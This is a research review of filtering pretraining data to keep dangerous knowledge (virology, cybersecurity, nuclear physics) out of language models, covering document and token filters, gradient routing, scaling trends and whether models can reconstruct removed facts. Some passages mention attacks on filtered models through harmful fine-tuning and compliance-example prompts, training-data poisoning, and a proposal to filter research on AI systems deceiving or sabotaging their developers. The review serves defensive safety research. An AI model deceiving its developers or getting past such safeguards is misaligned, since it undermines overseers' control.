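The simplest way filtering can fail is by missing a document it should remove. In tests, the keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used caught 98% of such documents, but most of them were either scientific papers from the collection that had supplied the keywords or a language model's rewrites of such papers as lectures, exams or articles. The test also included ordinary web pages, but only ones that the keyword list had already flagged, so it could not count the web pages that the list had missed. The 98% figure is therefore good evidence about scientific papers and close retellings of them, but weak evidence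 about blogs or forum posts.

The list caught so much partly because it also flagged a lot of harmless text. In a test that used only papers and rewritten papers, only 58% of the documents it flagged belonged to the forget domain, and the share fell to 44% when the test also included web pages. Adding the classifier reduced deletions, but some were still odd. O'Brien and colleagues' random sample of what the weak filter removed from the annealing data includes a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying.

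A second kind of leak is a relevant passage inside an otherwise unrelated document. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that picked up some basic French from occasional French sentences in its English training documents. A document filter can either keep such a document, including the passage, or delete it and lose everything else in it.

Developers may also deliberately keep some text that helps with a dangerous subject, because much of it is also ordinary science. Chen and colleagues found that the main drawback of filtering too aggressively was worse performance in chemistry and biology, so every cut-off trades some safety for some usefulness. Rathi and Radford add that a document can improve a capability without containing the relevant knowledge, and a classifier trained to recognise that knowledge will not flag such a document.

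Removing every labelled document from training can still leave a model quite good at predicting text from the removed category. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) sorted children's stories into 48 topics. A model trained without any stories labelled as being about deadlines could still predict such stories as well as an unfiltered model did after 65% of its training, an effective compute slowdown of only about 1.5. Presumably it mostly needed ordinary English, which it learned from the other stories. Virology has more vocabulary of its own than deadlines do, but a measure based on predicting text will always partly reflect general language skill.

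### Filtering single tokens

Token filtering targets passages about the unwanted subject in documents that are mostly about something else. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, one document describes a hydroponic farm and briefly mentions salmonella. A token filter can remove the words about the disease and keep the text about farming. The researchers tried two ways of keeping the model from learning such words.

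In loss masking, the model receives the medical tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. The sentence stays intact, which helps the model learn from the words that follow, but the model may still learn something about the medical words from their context. In removal, the developer also replaces each medical token with a blank marker. This prevents the model from learning about the medical words in this way, because they no longer appear in the input, but it leaves the text incomplete.

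To compare token and document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters, setting each filter to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured loss, the model's average error in predicting text, on medical and biological papers. For the same increase in medical loss, the token filter raised biology loss less. It keeps more useful material because it can remove a sentence without deleting the whole document.

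With 1.8-billion-parameter models, filtering lowered scores on two medical entrance and licensing exams to about chance. The token-filtered models did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects. When they answered health questions in their own words, another AI model judged their answers correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. Document filtering reduced this rate less.

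The difficulty is labelling single words. "Virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, and there are billions of tokens, too many to label by hand. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They found 600 features related to medicine in an existing model. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This let them label phrases such as "insert the catheter" as well as the word "catheter".

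Running this procedure on all the training data would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used the labels to train a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of each word. It reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web pages, compared with 0.94 for their document classifier, but the scores are for different tasks, and labelling individual words is harder. The token filter still removed medical knowledge more effectively than the document filter.

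Rathi and Radford found that label errors make filtering considerably less effective, but that a developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its cut-off. The filter then removes more medical tokens, but also more harmless ones. With enough pretraining compute, even a low-quality classifier could work well this way. The developer loses useful text, however, which matters more if it is already short of good data.

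### Steering a subject into removable parts

If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it like any other. Gradient routing tries to limit the damage by controlling where in the model the learning happens. For every example, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which is the direction and size of the change to each weight that would improve the prediction. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block or weaken some of these changes, depending on what the example is about.

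In one method for removing a capability, the developer adds extra neurons to some of the model's layers before training. When the model trains on text from the domain to be forgotten, the developer reduces or reverses the text's effect on the original neurons in those layers, so the text mainly changes the extra ones. The developer then deletes the extra neurons and briefly trains the model on harmless text to repair the damage from the deletion.

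Gradient routing can work even on unlabelled text, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In one experiment, they steered only the word "California" into a single position in the model's internal activity. After training, that position was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. In another, they set out to make a small model forget children's stories about forests and trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed the subject better than filtering did.

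Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of the network for the forget domain and treat the training text in three ways:

- Text labelled as forget-domain changes only the reserved part.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the model with the reserved part switched off, so the rest learns to work without it.
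- Text without a confident label trains the whole model as usual.

At the end, they set the reserved weights to zero. They first tested this by training a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and trying to remove its Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. When 1% was unlabelled, selective gradient masking left the model about as bad at Spanish as a perfect filter would have. It also weakened the model's English to about the level the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

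Shilov and colleagues measured leakage by how much Spanish text an ordinary model would have to train on to become equally good at Spanish. In one run, the labels missed 144 million Spanish tokens, a fifth of the total. After the researchers deleted the reserved part of the model, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That amounts to about 0.7% of the missed text, compared with 100%, by definition, for ordinary filtering.

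Shilov and colleagues argue that the reserved part becomes the place where the model handles Spanish, so unlabelled Spanish mostly changes that part too. Measurements of the gradients support this. But unlabelled Spanish also changed the rest of the network almost as much as English did, and they do not fully explain why so little Spanish remained there. They suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

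Shilov and colleagues' second test used realistic label errors. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and aimed to keep biology out of it, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Since each article got only one topic, biology also appeared in articles labelled as medicine or chemistry. They compared selective gradient masking with a filter that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did, while its performance on the neighbouring subjects was between that of the two filtered models. Using the method was equivalent to losing about 5% of the training computation.

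These models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. Biology made up about 4% of the training tokens. Shilov and colleagues say dangerous material is probably rarer, and it is unclear whether the reserved part would specialise as well with far fewer labelled examples.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small separate module to each layer for each sensitive subject. The developer can switch any module on or off after training, for example to offer virology to a vaccine laboratory and withhold it from everyone else. GRAM needed one training run to cover the five combinations of subjects they tested, whereas filtering would require a separate run for each.

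Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text plus text about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Each subject supplied about 40 million tokens, or roughly 0.25% of the total, a more realistic proportion than in the Wikipedia test. GRAM removed the subjects about as well as filtering when the labels were complete, and they report that it worked far better than filtering when the labels were partial.

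Unlike filtering, both newer methods produce a complete model with the dangerous capability, which exists until the developer deletes the reserved part. A developer that releases only the reduced weights can delete the rest, but one that sells access to the full model has to keep it and protect it from theft. The developer also still trains on the dangerous text, so a routing error could let the released model learn from text that a filter would have deleted.

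### Behaviours that filtering does not suit

All these methods keep information out of the model, which is less useful when the unwanted behaviour needs little information. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by trying to get two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues to comply with harmful requests. One was trained on ordinary data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning and much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance.

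Maini and colleagues suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. That cannot be true of every kind of harm, since removing biology papers made models worse at biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore distinguish knowledge from propensities. Their evidence for the distinction is suggestive at best, because the toxicity models were much smaller than the biology models and were trained differently. A firmer test would filter both toxic text and biology papers from the same data and train otherwise identical models.

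Rathi and Radford offer an explanation that fits this distinction. To refuse medical questions, a filtered model only has to recognise words it has hardly trained on. Recognising toxic text requires it to detect hostile uses of familiar words, which it learns to do from toxic examples. Their models could tell medical text from other text but were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer that filtered out both subjects would therefore struggle to teach the model to treat them differently.

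Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, but the models trained with token filtering did not.

Chen and colleagues propose filtering out research papers that describe how an AI system might deceive its developers or sabotage their work. They hope this would make models both less able and less inclined to misbehave. If the distinction between knowledge and propensities is right, filtering is more likely to reduce ability than inclination. A model might lack a particular method of avoiding detection but still be willing to deceive, because it has read about deception in many novels and news stories.

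## Does filtering work better or worse on larger models?

Three groups have trained filtered models at a range of sizes, and all three found that larger filtered models fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size. In at least two of the three experiments, larger filtered models still got better at the subject the researchers had tried to remove, but the unfiltered models improved faster with size.

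Both findings concern models before anyone fine-tunes them to restore a missing capability. The amount of fine-tuning needed to restore it also changes with model size, but has to be measured separately.

### Measuring the gap in computation

A filtered model's loss on medical text is hard to interpret by itself. The effective compute slowdown turns it into a ratio:

effective compute slowdown = C_filtered ÷ C_matched

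Here C is training computation, and C_matched is the amount an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's loss. If the slowdown is 30, an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the filtered model with one-thirtieth of the training computation.

Rathi and Radford estimated C_matched from a series of unfiltered models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They plotted medical loss against training computation on logarithmic scales, where the relationship is nearly linear, and read off how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. Both figures grew with model size. The filtered models' lines were also less steep, so extra computation improved their medical predictions less.

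These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes. The models were compute-optimal, meaning that training text grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so training computation grew roughly with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means the largest document-filtered model matches an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters, and a 7,000-fold slowdown means the largest token-filtered model matches one of about 22 million.

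The smallest unfiltered model in the series was nearly three times that size. It used about 1/900 as much computation as the largest, so the figure of 7,000 appears to come from extending the line beyond the models that Rathi and Radford trained. The slowdown is clearly very large, but the exact number is uncertain.

Loss may also exaggerate how much medical knowledge is missing. A model that was never trained to produce medical words will give them very low probabilities, even if it has learned something about what they mean. Shilov and colleagues correct for this in their own experiments by adjusting how readily the model produces each token before they measure its loss. Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models with medical exams and open-ended questions, and the results confirmed that much of the knowledge was missing. But their smaller models were too weak to get meaningful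 scores even without filtering, so the evidence that filtering works better on larger models comes only from loss.

The slowdown also depends on when the filtering starts. In models of up to 521 million parameters, token filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training. This matters for large training runs, where a developer might try to save money by filtering only the smaller collections of text used near the end.

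### Language models of up to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues extended the curve to larger models and other subjects. They trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, again using more training text for larger models. In this experiment the filtered models kept virology and lost cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language.

As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the three removed subjects but stayed close to them on general text and virology. GRAM, the method that puts each subject into a removable module, gave nearly the same results as filtering at every size, except for an unexpectedly good virology result at 5 billion parameters, which Roland and colleagues attribute to their training settings. They trained three models of each kind at the smaller sizes but only one at 2 billion and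 5 billion, so the results at those two sizes are less certain.

Roland and colleagues' slowdowns are not directly comparable with those for medicine, because they use a different method. They record the loss of one unfiltered model throughout its training and find the point at which it matched the finished filtered model. A partly trained large model needs more compute to reach a modest loss than a fully trained small one, so this method gives a smaller slowdown for the same filtered model. Both methods can still show whether the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with scale.

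Roland and colleagues speculate about why filtering works better on larger models. A small model trained on cybersecurity papers improves mostly by learning ordinary English and the habits of scientific writing, which a filtered model can learn from other papers. A larger model has already learned most of this, so more of its further improvement has to come from learning about cybersecurity itself. This explanation is plausible, and it would also account for the results on proteins.

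### Protein models

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models in the ESM-2 family at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. The models learn by predicting hidden amino acids in protein sequences, which are written as strings with one letter per amino acid.

They compared unfiltered models with models trained under four filters, each wider than the one before:

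- Tier 3 removed proteins from virus families that infect humans, or 0.11% of the sequences.
- Tier 2 removed proteins from families that infect any eukaryote, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi (0.26%).
- Tier 1 removed all viral proteins (0.88%).
- Tier 0 also removed proteins from other organisms that closely resemble viral ones (4.8%).

At 3 billion parameters they trained only the unfiltered, tier 1 and tier 0 models.

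In one test, the researchers measured loss on 5,161 viral proteins they had kept out of training. In another, the models predicted the effects of mutations, and the researchers correlated the models' rankings of those mutations with rankings from 31 laboratory experiments on viral proteins. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Parameters | Increase in viral loss, tier 1 | Further increase, tier 0 | Change in mutation correlation, tier 1 |
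|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

The losses are in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. An increase of 0.173 nats means the filtered model typically gave the correct amino acid a probability about 16% lower than the unfiltered model did. At 8 million parameters, the difference was less than 1%. Filtering had a statistically significant effect on mutation prediction only at the two largest model sizes.

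A third test measured how well the models predicted which distant parts of a protein chain touch when the protein folds. Tier 1 filtering reduced precision on viral proteins by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and 2.8 points at 3 billion. Loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model at every size, so the wider gap in the larger models did not come with worse general performance.

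Also removing tier 0, the non-viral lookalikes, made no measurable difference to the two smallest models, but it increased the loss gap by half at 3 billion parameters. Larger models apparently learn more about viral proteins from similar non-viral ones, an example of the wider problem that models can infer filtered knowledge from related material. Larger models may therefore need wider filters.

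The average also hides large differences between virus families. Among the families with enough test sequences to compare, retroviruses, which include HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in loss at 3 billion parameters. In the mutation tests, tier 1 filtering lowered the correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza, so a developer worried mainly about influenza could not rely on the average.

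Filtering probably removed more ability on retroviruses because the unfiltered models were much better at them than at other virus families. At the two largest model sizes, filtering tended to do more damage on the virus families where the unfiltered model was better. ESM-2 models are worse at viral proteins than other protein models are, so filtering might affect more virus families in a stronger model family.

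Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so part of the difference between any two sizes could be chance. The steady rise across all five sizes is less likely to be.

### Falling behind while still improving

The filtered protein models became better at viral proteins as they grew, but their viral loss fell more slowly than that of the unfiltered models. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for the tier 1 filtered model. The filtered model's gain was therefore 36% of the unfiltered model's (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), compared with 99% on non-viral mutations.

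A filtered model has a relative inability if it does worse than an otherwise identical unfiltered model. It has an absolute inability if it falls short of the level needed to cause a particular harm, however well the unfiltered model does. The slowdown measures only relative inability, so it can grow even as absolute inability disappears.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that an unfiltered model's loss on the forget domain is C^−0.10, where C is its training computation in arbitrary units, and that a filtered model's loss is C^−0.06. To find C_matched, set the two losses equal:

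C_matched^−0.10 = C^−0.06, so C_matched = C^0.6

The slowdown is C ÷ C^0.6, or C^0.4, which grows without limit.

| Computation (C) | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Difference in loss | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.575 | 0.177 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 0.316 | 0.501 | 0.185 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.251 | 0.437 | 0.185 | 251 |

Filtering works six times better at the bottom of the table than at the top when measured by the slowdown, but about equally well throughout when measured by the difference in loss. The filtered model's own loss falls from 0.575 to 0.437, so it still gets better at the subject the filtering was meant to remove.

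Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its loss reaches 0.398. The unfiltered model reaches that loss with 10,000 units of computation, while the filtered model needs about 4.6 million, or about 460 times as much. That delay could be valuable, but a developer that keeps scaling up will eventually reach the dangerous level anyway.

Real curves may not behave like this. The standard formula for a language model's loss includes a floor, because some text is unpredictable however large the model is. A filtered model might have a higher floor than an unfiltered one, since it can't learn an arbitrary fact, such as the name of a particular drug, from general text. If that floor is above the loss at which a model becomes dangerous, the absolute inability could persist at any scale.

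Absolute inability thus depends crucially on whether the filtered curve levels off or keeps falling, which we can't tell from the existing experiments. Rathi and Radford's models cover about a 900-fold range of compute, over which a slowly falling line and a curve approaching a high floor can look much the same. The protein results contain one hint of levelling off. Over the last third of training at 650 million parameters, Maiwald and colleagues saw the tier 0 model's viral loss fall by 0.010 nats, while the unfiltered model's fell by 0.037.

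### What larger models learn from missed examples

The favourable trend might still reverse if larger models can learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, tested whether larger models do learn more from rare material. They invented two tasks that ordinary text is very unlikely to contain. One required the model to learn a hidden ordering of 100 tokens, and the other a form of arithmetic in which the tokens stood for numbers. They mixed examples into the training data of language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, at rates as low as one example every ten batches. (A batch is the group of texts that a model processes before each update.)

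Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. They also solved examples they had not seen in training, so they had learned the underlying pattern as well as memorising individual cases.

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how long a model retains what it has learned. When a small model trains on a rare example, its weights shift slightly towards the right answer, but updates from ordinary text undo the change before the next rare one arrives. A larger model has the capacity to learn the common material well, so ordinary text causes weaker updates that interfere less with the rare task, and the model retains what it learned from one rare example until the next.

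They give a simple mathematical version. Each feature that a model could learn has a usefulness:

usefulness = how often the task appears × how much the feature reduces the error on that task

In a simplified setting, a model with room for N features learns the N most useful ones. Filtering makes a task rarer in the training data, so its features rank lower in usefulness. A larger model has room for more features, so a large enough one will still learn those for the filtered task.

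This is a concern for filtering, but the experiment did not test filtered data. The invented tasks were short and always had the same format, whereas the medical text that gets past a filter comes in many forms. Huang and colleagues also say that they did not test the largest models and cannot rule out different behaviour when examples are extremely rare, as dangerous material would be after good filtering.

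Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that models can start to learn facts suddenly as those facts become a larger share of the training data. They mixed invented biographies into web text and asked models for details such as a person's birthplace. Below a certain share, the models learned almost nothing from the biographies. A model with 70 million parameters still scored near zero after seeing each biography about 3,000 times, because the share was too small. Models of the same size began to remember the biographies when the share was higher.

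The explanation resembles packing a bag of limited size. A model reduces its overall loss most by using its capacity on whatever helps most often, and a rare fact has to compete with everything else on the web. In a larger model, the remaining web patterns are less valuable, so the rare fact becomes worth storing. Gu and colleagues derive a threshold frequency that falls as models grow:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 ÷ (model size)^(α + 1)

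Here α describes how quickly loss on web text falls as models get larger. In their experiments with biographies, the combined exponent was about 1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar pattern in three families of public models (Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2), using Wikipedia page visits as a rough measure of how common each fact was.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much larger a model must be to offset a filter. Suppose a filter catches 98% of the documents about a subject, as O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list did in their tests. If its misses are spread evenly across facts, each fact becomes 50 times rarer. The model size needed to learn these facts then rises by a factor of 50^(1/1.15), or about 30. A filtered model with 200 billion parameters would learn roughly as much about the subject as an unfiltered one with 7 billion.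 Catching 99.9% would raise the factor to about 400.

However, the filter's misses are unlikely to be spread evenly. It might remove every mention of a fact that appears only in scientific papers, in which case a model of any size could not learn that fact from the remaining data. But it might leave in most mentions of a fact that people mainly discuss on forums, in words the filter does not recognise. The average catch rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will learn a particular fact.

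The calculation also does not predict that the slowdown will shrink. An unfiltered model with 200 billion parameters would know far more about the subject than a filtered one of the same size, so the filtered model could become capable in absolute terms and still be far behind.

Shilov and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. They cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of documents needed stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. A filter that misses a fixed percentage of the dataset would let through more documents as the dataset grows, so larger models would need more accurate filters. The comparison is imperfect because poisoned documents, unlike a stray paragraph about virology, are designed to have as much influence as possible.

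In Shilov and colleagues' test with Spanish, filtering became much less effective as soon as a few Spanish texts got through. In Roland and colleagues' experiment at 800 million parameters, a filter that lacked labels for half the data left a slowdown of only about 1.2, while GRAM achieved about 1.7. Shilov and colleagues also tested selective gradient masking, which directs what the model learns about a subject into a removable part of the network. The proportion of missed Spanish that leaked into the rest of the model fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. These models are tiny, but if the trend continues, such methods could become more attractive than filtering at larger sizes.

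The strongest evidence against an early reversal comes from Rathi and Radford. Their token classifier disagreed with the reference labels about 11% of the time, and medicine is so common that plenty of medical text must have got through the filter. The slowdown still increased as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters. However, filters trained on coarser labels, which marked whole sentences or documents instead of single tokens, were slightly worse, and their disadvantage grew with model size. Filter quality may therefore matter more as models grow, even as filtering overall becomes more effective.

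The sudden transitions that Gu and colleagues reported are a reason not to rely too much on a smooth curve. They caution that results from small models may be little or no guide to what larger ones will learn from rare data. They expect the transitions to be less visible in a varied collection of real text, because each fact has its own threshold. Average loss on medical text could then fall gradually while the model learns individual facts suddenly. A developer worried about a few specific facts would need to test for them at each new model size.

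### How far the trend can be extended

Within the sizes tested, the evidence that the relative gap grows with model size is fairly strong, because the three groups all found this using different data, filters and ways of setting the length of training. Longer training also seems to help. At 650 million parameters, Maiwald and colleagues saw the loss gap for the tier 0 filter grow from 0.058 nats after 25,000 steps to 0.147 after 150,000, and it was still growing when they stopped. This is encouraging because developers often train models for longer than is compute-optimal.

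But the largest models in these experiments had between 1.8 billion and 5 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. Extending the curves to those models means assuming that the trend holds over a much wider range of computation than anyone has tested. Rathi and Radford call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters.

The models also lacked the later stages of training that make current systems more capable. Developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to teach models to reason through long problems. A model trained this way might get more use out of a small amount of biology than its loss on biology papers would suggest. Roland and colleagues say they do not know whether later training would strengthen or weaken the separation between subjects, and none of the three scaling curves includes reasoning training.

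Measuring loss makes this problem worse, because loss averages over every word in a document. Most words in a virology paper have little to do with dangerous capabilities. A large model could remain poor at predicting such papers and still have learned the few facts that would make it dangerous.

Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still be useful if the trend reversed. A model that had to work out forbidden material from fragments would need to write a long chain of reasoning, which would give a monitoring system more text in which to spot misuse. This would help a developer that runs the model on its own servers, but not one that has released the weights.

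## Can a model work out what was left out of its training data?

How much a model can reconstruct of what a filter removed, using the data that remains, depends partly on the kind of fact that is missing. In a mathematical account of why language models produce falsehoods, Kalai and Vempala (2024) distinguished arbitrary facts from systematic ones. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) give an example of each in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. One is that *The Shining* came out in 1977, which is arbitrary because no rule determines the date, so a model has to have seen it somewhere. The other is that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, which is systematic because a model that has learned how decimals work can get it right without having seen the two numbers together.

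### Why some gaps should last longer than others

In theory, filtering should prevent a model from working out arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala assume that every statement a model has not seen in training is equally likely to be true, and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that under these assumptions no learning algorithm can identify the missing truths. If every mention of a novel's date is removed, a very large model can guess it no better than a small one.

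They argue that scientific discoveries do not fit neatly into either class, because scientists often begin with a plausible guess. Between the statements a model has seen and the mass of arbitrary ones, they place a "frontier" of candidates that the training data makes plausible without settling. Let γ be the average chance that a candidate the model proposes is true. Then, on average:

true proposals ÷ false proposals = γ ÷ (1 − γ)

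The model produces one falsehood for every discovery if γ is one half, and nine if γ is one tenth. A filtered model that works out missing material will therefore also produce errors, and the user has to tell the two apart.

How hard it is to recover missing details from a model's guesses depends on whether the user can check each detail separately. Suppose a method has ten independent details and the model guesses each correctly half the time. It will get all ten right in about one attempt in a thousand. If the user can test the details one at a time, finding all ten will take about twenty guesses, or two per detail.

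Filtering should therefore last longest for measured values and for the practical laboratory know-how that papers often leave out. Neither can be derived from a general rule, and checking a guess by experiment may take days. Filtering should last the shortest time for mathematics, code and security skills, where the answers follow from definitions and a computer can often check them in seconds. Most dangerous subjects contain both kinds of knowledge, so a model trained on filtered data could work out some parts of a subject but not others.

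The boundary is also hard to predict. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. The models exactly reproduced some answers that researchers had published only after the models' knowledge cutoff, even though both fields look like catalogues of measurements. The models produced more of these answers when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. One-off facts from another science also helped, provided the training data included some material from the target field. A few documents that slip past a filter might therefore help a model more if it was also trained on a lot of neighbouring science.

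### Piecing together scattered evidence

A model could use out-of-context reasoning to rebuild a filtered fact during training, and neither the prompt nor the answer would show how it did so. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested this with geography in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They gave five large cities codenames such as City 50337, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the distance or direction from the codenamed city to a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away, and none identified the city behind the codename.

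When the researchers asked what City 50337 was, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred, assigning 57% probability to the local food when the other options were dishes from neighbouring countries.

The model was less reliable when the hidden fact was more complicated. In another test, the training data consisted of inputs and outputs for 19 arithmetic functions with meaningless names. The model could usually write out a simple function, such as adding 14, but struggled with some that combined multiplication and addition. When the researchers removed the names, so that nothing indicated there was a function to find, the model did poorly, though better than guessing.

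The city experiment was also unusually easy in one respect, because thousands of statements used the same codename and pointed to the same fact. Any evidence left in the data about a filtered virology result would be sparser, with no shared label to connect it. Treutlein and colleagues thought in 2024 that the models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

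A later study gives another reason why the experiment may overstate the danger to filtering. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) repeated some of these tasks with Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, and found that fine-tuning often did little more than add a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, pushing them toward a concept it already had. On this account, GPT-3.5 already had a concept of Paris, including its location and food, and fine-tuning only had to attach a new label to it. A model trained without any text about Paris would have no such concept.

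Wang and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively, and they studied short fine-tuning runs. Pretraining lasts far longer and can build new concepts, so their explanation leaves open whether a model could assemble a missing concept from related material.

Larger models seem to be better at this kind of inference. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned two later OpenAI models on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, one that always replied in German, one that gave wrong yes-or-no answers and one that used words beginning with vowels. They then showed the models sample replies and asked for the chatbot's name. GPT-4o could identify the German-speaking chatbot, while the smaller GPT-4o mini did poorly on all three.

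But GPT-4o also struggled with the other two. It became less likely to name the right chatbot after seeing replies made up mostly of words beginning with vowels. These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of size, because OpenAI's models may also differ in design and training. All of these models are now old, so their failures are poor evidence about what current models can infer.

### Reinventing algorithms

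Computer science should be among the easiest fields in which to rebuild missing knowledge, since algorithms can be worked out from the problems they solve and tested on a computer. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to make models forget 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. Training a new model without each algorithm would have cost too much, so they used unlearning, rewarding the model for readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm.

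They then gave the unlearned model a programming problem that needed the algorithm or a variant of it. The model could run code and submit a program, and a copy of the model criticized its failed attempts. It succeeded if its program passed the tests within a time limit designed to rule out slower methods. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm at each level of help. The table gives the average success rate over the 20 algorithms.

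| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking (4 billion parameters, reasons at length) | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (same size, does not) | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B (12 billion parameters, reasons at length) | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without a hint, all three models failed to recover the same 9 of the 20 algorithms. These included Strassen's method for multiplying matrices and the Hungarian algorithm for matching workers to jobs. At the other extreme, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model recovered Huffman coding, a way of compressing data, in 94% of attempts.

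The difficulty of the algorithms explains much of this pattern. Zhao and colleagues used difficulty ratings from a programming site and report that at least one model recovered 11 of the 12 easier algorithms, while none recovered any of the six hardest. An algorithm's length is a worse guide to whether models can recover it. All three models failed to find Moore's voting algorithm, which identifies the majority item in a list. It takes only a few lines of code but depends on a trick that isn't obvious.

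Reasoning mattered more than size. Of the two Qwen models, which are the same size, the one that reasons at length succeeded more than four times as often. Going from 4 billion to 12 billion parameters added only 5 points, although the larger model comes from a different family. This strengthens the concern that reasoning training could help a filtered model recover what it lacks, a possibility the filtering experiments on larger models did not test because they left out such training.

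More feedback helped the models succeed more often, but not on more algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 20.5% without any criticism of its failures and 36.6% with criticism from a stronger model. It solved 10 of the 20 algorithms at least once in both cases, and the same number when it criticised itself. For the other ten, it seems to have lacked an idea that it did not find just by trying again.

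### Why unlearning is an imperfect substitute for absence

Models may have remembered some of the algorithms they recovered instead of working them out. When tested for forgetting after unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking still revealed something about Dijkstra's algorithm in 28% of its answers, and it later recovered the algorithm in 56% of attempts. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat recovery after unlearning as an approximate upper limit on what a model could do if it had never seen the algorithm.

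That limit is less certain than it sounds, because unlearning can also damage abilities the model needs for the task. Gemma's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to an average of 68% after unlearning, and to 46% in the version that had unlearned how to invert the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a step in some compression software. General damage might partly explain why that version failed to reinvent the algorithm. Qwen3-4B-Thinking gives clearer evidence because it lost little of its mathematical ability. It never found the same algorithm by itself but succeeded every time with step-by-step hints, so it could evidently write the program once it had the method.

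A model can also fail because it has lost the cue it usually uses to recall something it still knows. Zhao and colleagues blocked four reasoning models from writing the names of the algorithms, without changing their weights, and success rates fell by an average of 23 points. Part of the drop after unlearning could therefore come from losing a cue, whereas a filtered model would lack both the cue and the knowledge.

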